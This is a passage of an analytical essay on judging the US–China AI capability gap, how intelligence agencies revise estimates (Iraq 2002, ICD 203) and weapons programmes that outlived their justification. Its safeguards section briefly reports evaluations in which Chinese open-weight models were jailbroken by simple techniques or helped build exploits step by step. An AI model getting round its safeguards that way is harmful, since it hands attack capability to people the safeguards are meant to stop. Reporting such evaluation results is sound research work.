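- CAISI's overall estimate fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2. However, CAISI's July results include no test of abstract reasoning, a field in which DeepSeek's model had done badly, so some of the fall may come from the change of tests.

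These figures suggest that the gap is smaller than it was at the end of 2024, but they don't show a steady decline. Anyone who wants to know whether a rival is catching up should compare estimates from the same evaluator using the same tests.

Estimates of America's AI lead have changed much more in news coverage than in measurements. On 17 July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, had put in doubt the lead of six to 12 months in which American leaders had taken comfort. Some of the evidence came from Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes on their answers. A week later, the British and American evaluators UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American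 models completed 28.5. In a test of building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws, the American models gained the most serious kind of control in about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

Kimi K3 could be popular with users and still be poor at hacking, so the two results are compatible. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi put the model at least four months behind overall and guessed six. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, problems with chips and a crackdown on distillation.

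thezvi also points out that the months themselves are "denser now", because AI is improving faster. Epoch AI's figures show how much this matters. In the first months of 2026, open-weight models were on average eight points behind on its general index, which corresponded to four months. Between September and early November, the top score rose from 166, for GPT-6 Astra, to 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. That is also eight points, but in only about two months. A follower could therefore remain eight points behind all year while its gap in months fell by half.

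A look-back gap measures how long ago the leader was at its rival's present level. It doesn't show how long the rival will take to catch up. Company A's first premise for starting to train now was that company B would match A's present model within six months. If B is eight points behind and A gained its last eight points in two months, the look-back method puts B two months behind. But if B improves at half that rate, it will need four months to reach A's present level.

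### Chips, money and people

Tests show what a rival has already built, while its computing power gives some idea of what it could build next. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

A rough calculation turns this ratio into a delay. A follower can reach the leader's present level by adding chips and by using better algorithms, which get more from each chip. Epoch AI finds that additions of computing capacity double about every nine months, and Sytsma's model has AI software doubling in efficiency every six. If China's chips and software both improve at these rates, it needs

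log₂(7.2) ÷ (1/9 + 1/6) ≈ 10 months

to reach the effective computing power that the United States has now.

This estimate doesn't rely on any benchmark, but it has weaknesses. Companies train the models, so a country's AI capability depends partly on how its chips are divided among its developers. Chinese developers also use data centres abroad and smuggled chips, which a count by country may attribute to other countries. If they could use 20% of the world's computing power, the ratio would be 3.6 to 1 and the delay about seven months. That is close to CAISI's results, although the agreement may be a coincidence.

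If a follower trails the leader on tests by much less time than its chip supply implies, the chip figures can't show why. The follower may have copied the leader, found better algorithms or concentrated its chips in one project, or the tests may overstate its capability.

Outsiders can also check a claim about how many chips a data centre runs against the site's power supply, which is hard to hide. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including its cooling, a 100-megawatt site can run at most about 71,000 of them. The power supply doesn't show whether the chips are used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

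Company accounts are also useful, but less directly. Z.ai can raise far more money than it earns, so its revenue alone would have led to a low estimate of its ability. CAISI reports that its revenue was only $105 million in 2025, while OpenAI plans to spend hundreds of billions on computing. But Z.ai listed its shares in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and by July it was worth about $65 billion.

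Publications and hiring are weaker evidence of how capable a rival is today. China's large share of AI papers, which Graylin cites, shows it has many researchers. But developers have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret, so a count of papers may miss the most important work. Job advertisements can reveal a new project, and researchers who change employers take knowledge with them. These signs are most useful for anticipating what a rival may attempt, for example if a company that has only made chatbots begins to hire chip designers.

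### Whether a follower could lead

A high score shows that a model has an ability, but not how its developer produced it. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

The best evidence of such copying comes from the records of the developer whose model was copied, such as Anthropic's count of exchanges through fraudulent accounts. A model's behaviour can also suggest copying, for example if it identifies itself as another company's model. This is weaker evidence because the internet contains a lot of text written by American models, and a rival developer may collect some of it by accident.

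Uneven abilities are a third possible sign of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at building exploits. This is plausible because American companies try to block requests for such work, which leaves less of it to copy. But Moonshot may instead have trained its model less in that field.

GLM-5.3's capability is harder to explain by copying. Z.ai says it built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2 and improved it through more reinforcement learning and artificial training environments. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as the previous model at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). If Z.ai's account is accurate, its own training produced most of this rapid progress, in a field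 where copying ought to be difficult. Z.ai might still have used American models to create the training environments.

Whether a rival's capability was copied matters more for some decisions than others. A bank that fears attacks with GLM-5.3 needn't care where the model's skill came from, but Company A does, because the answer affects whether B could pull ahead during a pause. Interconnects AI describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. A steady four-month gap is consistent with either a rival that could take the lead or one that could only follow.

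A follower that reached some important ability first would be better evidence. Kimi K3.1 Pro has come close. Willison reports that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' main index in October, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. That makes it harder to argue that Chinese developers can only copy, but the score comes from public tests, where Chinese models tend to do best.

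### Matching a model and running it at scale

A rival with an equally good model may be unable to use it as widely. If two countries had equally efficient models and the leader had 7.2 times the computing power, the leader could run about seven times as many copies. This matters most for work that can be divided among many copies, such as searching software for flaws or running experiments in AI research. An evaluator who gives both models the same budget for each task will not detect this difference in scale.

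Efficiency can offset some of it. CAISI compared the cost of tasks that both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, solved. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. But these figures are based on the developers' prices, and charging less doesn't give a company more chips. thezvi notes that Moonshot reported all of Kimi K3's results at maximum effort, which typically uses many more tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) than similar tests of American models. Matching those results for millions of customers would take a lot of computing power.

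Open-weight models complicate the comparison because anyone can run them on their own chips. The House committee found that Chinese ones are already widely used across the American economy. This lets Chinese models spread much further than China's own data centres would allow, but Chinese developers can't use those chips to train their next model. A good score doesn't guarantee wide use. CAISI called Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking an improvement on previous open-weight models, but a month after release it had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point.

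### Safeguards and intentions

Capability tests reveal little about safeguards, so evaluators have to test those separately. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the frontier in capability but refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious single requests, so a test limited to those would have made its safeguards look fairly strong. But it never refused when CAISI gave it the tools to build an exploit step by step.

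Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. In any case, people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards altogether.

A developer whose model has weak safeguards may still care about safety. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety tests and security work, according to eWeek. It may have tried to make the model safe and failed, or it may have wanted to look responsible. The company's internal discussions and what it does after seeing such results would help distinguish these explanations.

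Benchmarks are even less useful for judging a rival's intentions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores don't show whether Moonshot is pursuing superintelligence, or whether Beijing would let the company continue if American developers paused. Large new data centres are slightly better evidence, because a company has to commit money to them in advance, but it would also build them to serve ordinary customers. The methods in this section can therefore help A judge whether B is within six months of it. To judge whether B would keep up its pace during a pause, A needs evidence about B's budgets, chip orders and response to earlier delays, and perhaps secret information that only a government can collect.

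## How do governments form and revise judgements about rivals?

Governments can collect information about a rival's budgets, orders and private plans that companies and researchers cannot get. Analysts have to decide how far to trust each secret report, combine it with other evidence and tell a president or minister what they conclude. The United States has a formal process for this, which it tightened after wrongly judging that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

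### How agencies produce an estimate

The most authoritative American judgement on a foreign question is a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint view from all the intelligence agencies. Officials, members of Congress or military commanders ask for one. A senior officer of the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the agencies' analysis, sets out the questions it should answer. A drafter then writes the estimate from what the agencies have collected, such as agents' reports, intercepted messages and satellite images.

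Specialists from each agency comment on the draft estimate and argue over it at a joint meeting. An agency that fails to persuade the others can put its dissent in a footnote. Outside experts normally read the result before the heads of the agencies approve it. The process usually takes three to six months, although during the Suez crisis of 1956 the agencies produced a draft in about 30 minutes. They update an estimate by writing a new one, or by issuing shorter reports in the meantime.

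That is slow for AI. If a Chinese developer is four months behind, it could match the American model discussed in an estimate before the agencies finish writing it.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, was making chemical weapons again and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded five months later and found that Iraq had no substantial stocks of biological or chemical weapons and had not tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991. A presidential commission that investigated the failure wrote in 2005, in the chapter *Case Study: Iraq*, that "these assessments were all wrong."

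The agencies had good reasons to be suspicious. Iraq had used chemical weapons before, and it had hidden its nuclear work so well that the agencies badly underestimated it before the 1991 Gulf War. After the war, Iraq kept deceiving United Nations inspectors. Once the inspectors left in 1998, the agencies had no human source of their own inside Iraq reporting on these weapons. The commission considered it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had them, but blamed analysts for letting that hypothesis become a presumption, so that they began to require proof that Iraq had no weapons.

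Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes show how this worked. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The commission observed that analysts had built a theory that was almost impossible to disprove, because they counted even the evidence against it as support.

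Analysts made a similar mistake about evidence they could not find. Suppose they are 80% sure that a weapons programme exists. If it does, an inspection has an 80% chance of missing it, and if it doesn't, the inspectors will certainly find nothing. After one unsuccessful inspection, the probability that the programme exists should be

(0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 76%.

After five independent inspections that find nothing, the probability that Iraq has a weapons programme should be about 57%. If Iraq is good at hiding things, a failed search is weak evidence that it has no programme, but the failure can't be evidence that Iraq has one. When inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no weapons work at a vaccine institute that the agencies had called a production site, many analysts attributed this to inexperienced inspectors and Iraqi deception.

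Some of the estimate's conclusions also rested on a chain of earlier guesses, a problem that investigators called layering. Analysts thought a type of tanker truck might be a sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Largely on that basis, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. From this they concluded that Iraq had resumed production and might have as much as 500 tonnes of chemical agent. The estimate gave readers this figure without showing them the chain of guesses behind it. If each of three guesses in a chain is 70% likely given the one before, the chance that all three are right is only 34% (0.7³).

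The agencies had ways to catch such errors but made little use of them. They had "red teams" to argue the other side, but nobody saw a need for one. The CIA asked contractors to examine the tubes, but gave them only its own information and one day to do the work. The agencies completed the estimate in 19 days and skipped the outside review. Other agencies had disagreed with the CIA about the tubes for more than a year, but the director of central intelligence learned of the dispute only while the estimate was being drafted.

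New evidence also didn't reach the people who needed it. Almost all the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Serious doubts about him emerged within the agencies after October, but nobody passed them on to Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was then trying to remove doubtful claims from a speech to the United Nations.

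The analysts all told the commission that political pressure had not changed their judgements, and it found no evidence that it had. But the commission had no mandate to examine how politicians used the intelligence. Its findings therefore explain why the estimate was wrong, but do not show whether a more careful one would have prevented the war.

### What analysts must now do

In 2004 Congress required the agencies to have their analysis evaluated, including how well it expressed uncertainty. They adopted common standards in 2007. The current rules, Intelligence Community Directive 203, are in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Several of these rules correspond closely to the mistakes over Iraq.

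Analysts must distinguish information from assumptions and judgements. They should state any assumption that an argument depends on or that fills an important gap in the evidence, and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that would change their judgement. These rules cover most of what is needed to track a premise that a decision depends on.

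The directive also gives fixed meanings to words about probability. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Confidence is separate from probability and describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst might think it likely that a Chinese developer will catch up within six months but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one public benchmark. Analysts must not state a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence. However, the National Intelligence University points out that the agencies were never given a definition of confidence levels, so they use them inconsistently.

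Analysts must also consider plausible alternatives, tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies, and explain how a major judgement differs from earlier ones. As an exception, recurrent reports, such as daily crisis reports, must mention changes but need not confirm that a judgement is unchanged. This saves time, but when a report doesn't mention an old premise, the reader can't tell whether anyone has rechecked it.

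The directive applies only to intelligence agencies. An official who says on television that China is about to overtake America doesn't have to give a probability, list assumptions or mention dissent.

### A Key Assumptions Check, step by step

Agencies also teach analysts ways to examine their own reasoning. One of the simplest in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* is the Key Assumptions Check. Suppose analysts have concluded that a Chinese developer will match today's best American model within six months. They would go through four steps:

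1. They write down the conclusion as it stands, so that everyone is discussing the same claim.
2. They list everything that must be true for it to hold, including what nobody has said. Here the list might include that public tests measure the abilities that matter, that Chinese developers will have enough chips, and that they can still learn from American models.
3. They challenge each item. They ask why it must be true, how sure they are, and whether it was truer in the past than it is now.
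4. They keep only the items that the conclusion needs, and note what evidence would undermine each one.

In the third step, the analysts would probably question whether Chinese developers can keep learning from American models. Those developers have gained from distillation, but if American companies are now blocking it, past progress may be a poor guide to the next six months. The analysts would then treat continued access as uncertain. They might estimate the catch-up time twice, with and without access, and watch for large numbers of fraudulent accounts as an indicator.

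The check takes little effort, and it makes people state assumptions they had taken for granted. But people who share a belief tend to list the same assumptions and find the same ones obvious. A group of Iraq analysts in 2002 might well have written "Iraq is hiding its weapons" and agreed they were sure of it. There is also little good evidence on how much such techniques improve accuracy. The check is probably most useful when at least one participant doubts the conclusion.

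### The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. It wanted Congress to fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to give AI supplies the highest priority in defence purchasing. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

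*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report, shows that China badly wanted to be strong in AI. In 2017 the Chinese government had published a plan to lead the world in the field by 2030. By one estimate, it had put more than $150 billion into its chip industry over a decade, and about 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models.

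The chapter does not show that China was racing to AGI. Critics noticed that the report, which is almost 800 pages long, mentioned AGI only in the recommendation to build it. The Chinese policies in the chapter are mostly about industry, self-sufficiency and military uses. With the "AI+" initiative of 2024, for example, the premier wanted to integrate digital technology with the rest of the economy.

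The Commission judged that the United States led in models, computing power and advanced chips, and its evidence did not suggest that China was about to win. Engineers and industry insiders had told the New York Times that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and Alibaba's chairman put the gap at two years or more. Analysts with a more favourable view of China's progress thought that its best models matched GPT-4 on some measures by June 2024, but OpenAI had released that model 15 months earlier.

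Critics also found technical mistakes, such as references to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed. These suggest that no specialist had checked the text carefully, but they have little bearing on what China intends. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's definition of AGI is a more serious problem. It describes AGI as AI that is as good as or better than humans in every cognitive domain, and also as AI that would surpass the sharpest humans at every task. A system as good as an average person would meet the first standard but not the second, so Congress could not tell when the programme had succeeded.

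Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, gave a better defence in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said that everyone seemed to be heading for AGI and that the United States had to be the first mover. This argument can hold even if China is not yet racing, but only if the first mover gains a lasting advantage, which is also uncertain. The commission could have recommended the programme on Kuiken's grounds while admitting that there was little evidence of a Chinese race. The commissioners may also have seen secret evidence, but then they could have said they were relying on it.

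Events since then have strengthened one premise but not the other. DeepSeek's R1, released two months after the recommendation, showed that Chinese developers were closer than the Commission's sources had thought. Evidence that the Chinese state is seeking AGI remains weak, and Chan thinks the state is not seeking it. *Two Loops* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026), written by the Commission's own staff and published in March, describes a different strategy, in which China's open models make it cheap to use AI in factories, logistics and robotics, and this use strengthens its manufacturing and produces real-world data. This is serious competition, but a crash programme to build AGI is not an obvious response to it.

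The Commission's priorities have also changed. Its first proposal in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) was to create a single body to deal with China's evasion of export controls and sanctions. This does not retract the 2024 recommendation. Congress would have learned more from a short note on which of the 2024 premises the Commission still held than from a new list.

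### What American agencies assess about China's AI

A law for the 2021 financial year requires U.S. intelligence agencies to publish a summary of their views every year. The latest report (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) covers threats of all kinds, mainly over the following year, and uses information available up to 14 March. In it, the agencies call AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the "most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

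That description would be true whether China were two months or two years behind. The previous year's assessment was more specific. Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US* quotes the agencies as writing that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. By the directive's scale, they were 95–99% sure that the strategy existed, not that it would succeed.

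A yearly report is also too infrequent for a premise that can change with one model release. By December, the March assessment is nine months old, which is longer than most estimates of the gap between the two countries. Agencies can send updates to policymakers at any time, and the National Intelligence Council offers them more detail in classified briefings. But the public can't tell whether an official's autumn claim agrees with the latest classified assessment.

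The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to assess foreign AI more regularly. CAISI was to compare American and foreign systems and assess the state of international competition, while intelligence agencies and others were to collect and share intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects. The Defense Department and the intelligence director's office were to keep updating a comparison of how far each country's security services had adopted AI.

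CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Z.ai models are the most visible result of the plan's tasks, which together cover what China can build and how widely it uses AI. None of those tasks was to assess whether China would slow down if American developers did, although the argument against pausing depends on the answer.

### Huawei and the export of Nvidia's chips

American decisions on chip exports have relied on a claim that is much easier to check than a rival's intentions. In April 2025 the government required Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier export controls. In July the government said it would grant licences. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which does more than six times as many calculations per second as the H20.

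Supporters argued that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, would otherwise supply the market. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made this case for the H20. When Trump approved the H200, Bloomberg reported that officials had concluded Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance. They also expected that Huawei could make a few million Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Six months earlier, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025.

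The part of the claim about performance has some support. Huawei said in 2024 that the 910C was comparable to Nvidia's H100, the chip on which the H200 is based. Huawei's largest system can compete with Nvidia's because it links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. But Huawei's claims need checking, because researchers who examined an earlier chip, the 910B, attributed only three-quarters of its advertised improvement to better hardware, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

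The number of chips matters more. Huawei could build about 520 of its large systems from 200,000 chips, or 7,800 from three million. If it can make millions, H200 sales mostly replace chips that Chinese developers could have bought at home. Otherwise, the sales give them computing power they would not have had. The December decision therefore depended on a production forecast at least ten times higher than the June figure for the year before.

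Most of the public evidence suggests that China is short of high-end AI chips. In 2024 the Commission thought China was unlikely to catch up in making these chips at scale with existing technology, partly because so many of the chips it made were faulty. The low estimate of Huawei's output that Anthropic cites and Chinese developers' complaints about chips also suggest a shortage. Beijing's restrictions on buying the H200 are compatible with either a shortage or confidence in Huawei.

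Supporters of the sales have a second argument, which holds even if Huawei is not close to matching Nvidia. Developers who use Nvidia's chips also write programs for its software, CUDA, which makes it harder for them to switch. Cutting them off could push them towards Huawei's alternative. Mobile phones offer a precedent. After Washington restricted Huawei's access to Google's Android system in 2019, the company developed its own, which was running on more than 900 million devices five years later. This is a reasonable argument for selling some chips, but it concerns China's dependence over many years, not whether Huawei could already match Nvidia in 2025.

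Officials revised the production estimate between June and December 2025 but did not publish their evidence for the change. The later figure was for 2026, so they can now compare it with what Huawei produced, though there is little public sign that they have. A comparison would reveal little secret information and would show whether the next export decision should use the same premise.

### How Beijing judges Washington

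China's leaders have said fairly consistently that the United States is trying to hold their country back. In March 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, cited foreign "containment" as a reason to speed up technological self-reliance. Xi Jinping has urged scientists to overcome "chokepoints", technologies that other countries could cut off. Chinese companies act on the same fear. Huawei developed its own tools for building AI models partly in case the US government blocked access to American ones.

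These statements and actions show that China expects further restrictions, but not whether its leaders think the United States is racing to superintelligence, or whether they would believe an American offer to pause. Public statements are also meant to persuade, so officials may exaggerate their private views in a speech about containment.

A Chinese analyst looking for proof that the United States is racing could cite the Commission's 2024 recommendation for a Manhattan Project, which is more explicit than anything the Commission found in Chinese policy. But the Commission only gives advice, so the analyst would be wrong to treat the recommendation as a decision by the American government. Americans could make the same mistake by treating an essay in a Chinese Communist Party journal as a decision by the Chinese government.

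China publishes defence white papers but no annual intelligence assessment like the American one. Outsiders can compare its public claims with its purchases and rules, as with the H200, but they don't know how its agencies record assumptions or dissent. They also don't know what its intelligence services tell Xi about American AI companies, or whether anyone corrects it when it turns out to be wrong.

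## When have weapons programmes continued after their justification failed?

A weapons programme does not necessarily change when the estimate that justified it is corrected. Several times in the twentieth century, Britain and the United States built weapons because they expected a rival to get ahead, and kept building them after the rival fell short of that expectation. They sometimes had other good reasons to continue, so continuing was not necessarily a mistake.

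### The German atomic bomb

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who was leading the early American work on an atomic bomb, wrote to Vannevar Bush, the government's research chief. He warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before America expected to have its own. Five days earlier Bush had won President Roosevelt's approval to move from experiments to production. The premise behind the hurry was that Germany was building a bomb and was ahead. Houghton, in a history of American efforts to spy on the German programme, finds that American scientists agreed Germany was ahead and differed only over whether its lead was six months or as much as three years.

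Some of their reasons were good. Germany had many of the world's best physicists, and its army had captured Europe's most productive uranium mine and only working plant for heavy water, which is useful in reactors. Other reasons rested on poor evidence. A report that Germany had already achieved a chain reaction had passed through at least three people before it reached Compton. The chemist Harold Urey assumed that Germany had started a year before America and worked just as efficiently. He expected America to need two years to get a plant for separating uranium running, so he concluded that Germany would need one. Apart from the assumed head start, his estimate contained no information about Germany.

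The British had better information than the Americans. Preston (2017) describes the reports of Paul Rosbaud, an adviser to a German scientific publisher, who told the British that German atomic research was going slowly. The Americans had still not seen these reports in the spring of 1943. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account that deserves less weight, adds that by the summer of 1942 the British knew the heavy water was going to a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig. These destinations suggested small experiments rather than one large project.

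General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, chose the opposite default. He later wrote that, without positive knowledge to the contrary, he had to assume that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of its government and industry. This was prudent, because wrongly assuming that Hitler had no bomb could have been catastrophic. But it made the premise very hard to disprove. When German physicists openly published papers on subjects that America kept secret, American analysts took this for a trick rather than a lack of interest, much as their successors did with Iraq's aluminium tubes. Vannevar Bush tried to find a German plant by its electricity use, found nothing, and concluded that such a plant could be drawing power from the ordinary grid.

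Groves sent the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, into Europe behind the advancing armies. In late 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that German physicists had left in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and could not build one before the war ended. Bush was soon convinced, and told General Eisenhower's chief of staff that the army could take a couple more years to win the war if necessary. Groves was more guarded in writing, reporting in March 1945 that the evidence tended to confirm that "the Germans are now behind us".

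By the end of 1944, the people directing the project knew that its original premise had failed, but most of the people building the bomb did not. In a comment on *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012), Groves's biographer Stan Norris says Groves became convinced of this at the end of November or the beginning of December. According to Norris, Groves tried to limit who heard the news so that the scientists would keep working, but Norris is unsure how far it spread.

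The Alsos mission outlived its original purpose. In September 1944 Major Robert Furman, who ran Groves's foreign intelligence, wrote that he would close the atomic part of the mission once there were signs that Germany had made no progress. In December Goudsmit wrote to his wife that he might be home around Christmas. Instead, in January 1945 the army gave the mission more staff and, for the first time, its own equipment. Its main task was now to keep German uranium, laboratories and scientists out of Soviet hands. Some officials in Washington also wanted to remove the last doubts about Germany, but Houghton treats the Soviet Union as the main reason. This is a very clear case of substitution, because Furman had put the condition for stopping in writing and it had been met.

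### Rotblat's departure and the turn to Japan

*Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article by Joseph Rotblat, describes how he left the bomb project when his reason for joining it no longer held. Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its own project, and he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The chief of intelligence had forbidden him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so he told them he was worried about his wife in Poland.

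Norris compared Rotblat's account of the dinner with Groves's appointment book and found that Groves was at Los Alamos twice in March 1944, so the dinner could have happened. But Rotblat stayed for another eight months. In an interview published in 1996, he said that he asked to leave a few days after James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him of an intelligence report that Germany was not working on a bomb. This timing suggests that the news about Germany mattered more than the remark about the Soviets.

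Wellerstein reports a more serious challenge from Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown, who thinks Rotblat was partly pushed out of the project. In late 1944, French scientists who had worked on the project were returning to Paris, where their former chief was a known Communist, and this was causing a row between Washington and London. Chadwick had an interest in removing everyone who was not British from his team, and Rotblat had declined to become British. Brown also points out that Rotblat went on teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would join Britain's own bomb programme. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013), published in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, finds that Rotblat's papers contradict parts of his account.

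Brown's evidence makes it less likely that Rotblat resigned for purely moral reasons, but he may well have wanted to leave at a moment when it also suited Chadwick. For the history of the premise, the more important part of Rotblat's account is that the chief of intelligence did not want other scientists to hear that someone was leaving because the German threat was over. Norris's remark about Groves is consistent with this.

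Rotblat also explains why other scientists stayed. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some expected it to save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

*"Always" the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) shows that officials discussed using the bomb against Japan as early as May 1943. On 5 May the Military Policy Committee, which oversaw the project, considered where to use the first bomb, and most members seemed to favour the Japanese fleet at Truk, a harbour in the Pacific. In April 1945 Groves wrote to the secretary of war that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". But Rotblat told Makhijani that the scientists never imagined using the bomb against Japan, and Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, was amazed to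 learn of the 1943 meeting in 1995.

Groves's "always" is probably too strong. Makhijani calls the 1943 discussion a blue-sky exercise, and nobody then knew when the bomb would be ready. His other evidence that Japan was the intended target is that the project chose the B-29, which had the range for the Pacific, when it could have adapted a British Lancaster. But the head of the air force insisted on an American aircraft, which would explain the choice even if Japan was not yet the target.

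The minutes of the May meeting also support the view that fear of Germany was sincere. The committee preferred a Japanese target partly because Germany would be more likely to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. That reasoning makes sense only if the members believed Germany had its own programme. So the scientists were right that Germany was the reason for building a bomb quickly, but they did not know that Japan was already a candidate target.

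The shift became clearer in September 1944, two months before Strasbourg. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), the president and the prime minister agreed that when a bomb was available it "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes Wellerstein's view that the project moved gradually from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon. The intended target also changed, according to Malloy's *'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'*. Early discussions in Washington concerned a military target, and the assumption that the bomb would destroy cities apparently arose at Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944. If so, some people there were thinking about targets well before the earliest time that the scientists Makhijani interviewed could remember doing so.

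The best case for continuing after Strasbourg is that the United States was still fighting a terrible war against Japan, and a bomb might end it sooner. Many people who knew everything about the German failure would have continued for that reason. But making Japan surrender probably required using the bomb, which deterring Germany did not, and Japan had no bomb with which to retaliate. This justification therefore depended on premises that the 1942 one did not, above all that Japan would not surrender soon without the bomb. Officials also had reasons to finish the bomb that did not depend on what any enemy was doing. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that if the project failed it would face "relentless investigation and criticism".

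### Britain's contingent battleships

Britain had faced a milder version of the same problem a generation earlier. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made older ones nearly obsolete, and Germany began building ships of the same kind. In the winter of 1908–09 the Admiralty, which ran the navy, came to believe that Germany was secretly building faster than its published programme allowed. Germany had indeed promised contracts for two ships before its parliament approved the money, and its main arms maker, Krupp, had enlarged its works. H. H. Mulliner, who managed a British armaments company that wanted naval orders, was among those who had pressed the government about Krupp's expansion.

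On 16 March 1909 the navy minister, Reginald McKenna, told the House of Commons that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts (here including battlecruisers) by the spring of 1912. Britain would have 16 if it ordered four that year. The Admiralty thought Germany could reach 21, and Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, spoke of as many as 25. The government asked for four ships at once and for power to order four more, the "contingent" ships, if they proved necessary. The Conservatives and much of the press wanted all eight immediately.

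The contingent ships were a sensible idea. They let the government prepare for a danger without assuming it was real, and watch German shipyards before spending most of the money. But nobody had said what number of German keels would show whether the four ships were needed.

On 26 July McKenna announced that Britain would build all four contingent ships. He pointed out that Italy and Austria-Hungary, both Germany's allies, now planned four large ships each, but he gave no new proof that Germany had sped up. Italy and Austria-Hungary were also rivals, building largely against each other. Neither completed its first dreadnought until late 1912 or later, while Britain wanted the contingent ships ready by March 1912. McKenna gave the new justification before anyone could be sure that the old one had failed, so he was not covering up a known error. But from then on, the order no longer depended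 on whether the German forecast came true.

The prediction did not come true. On 1 April 1912 Germany had nine dreadnoughts in service. In March 1909 the German navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, had said there would be 13 by the autumn of 1912, and he was right. British ministers had heard his figure but not trusted it.

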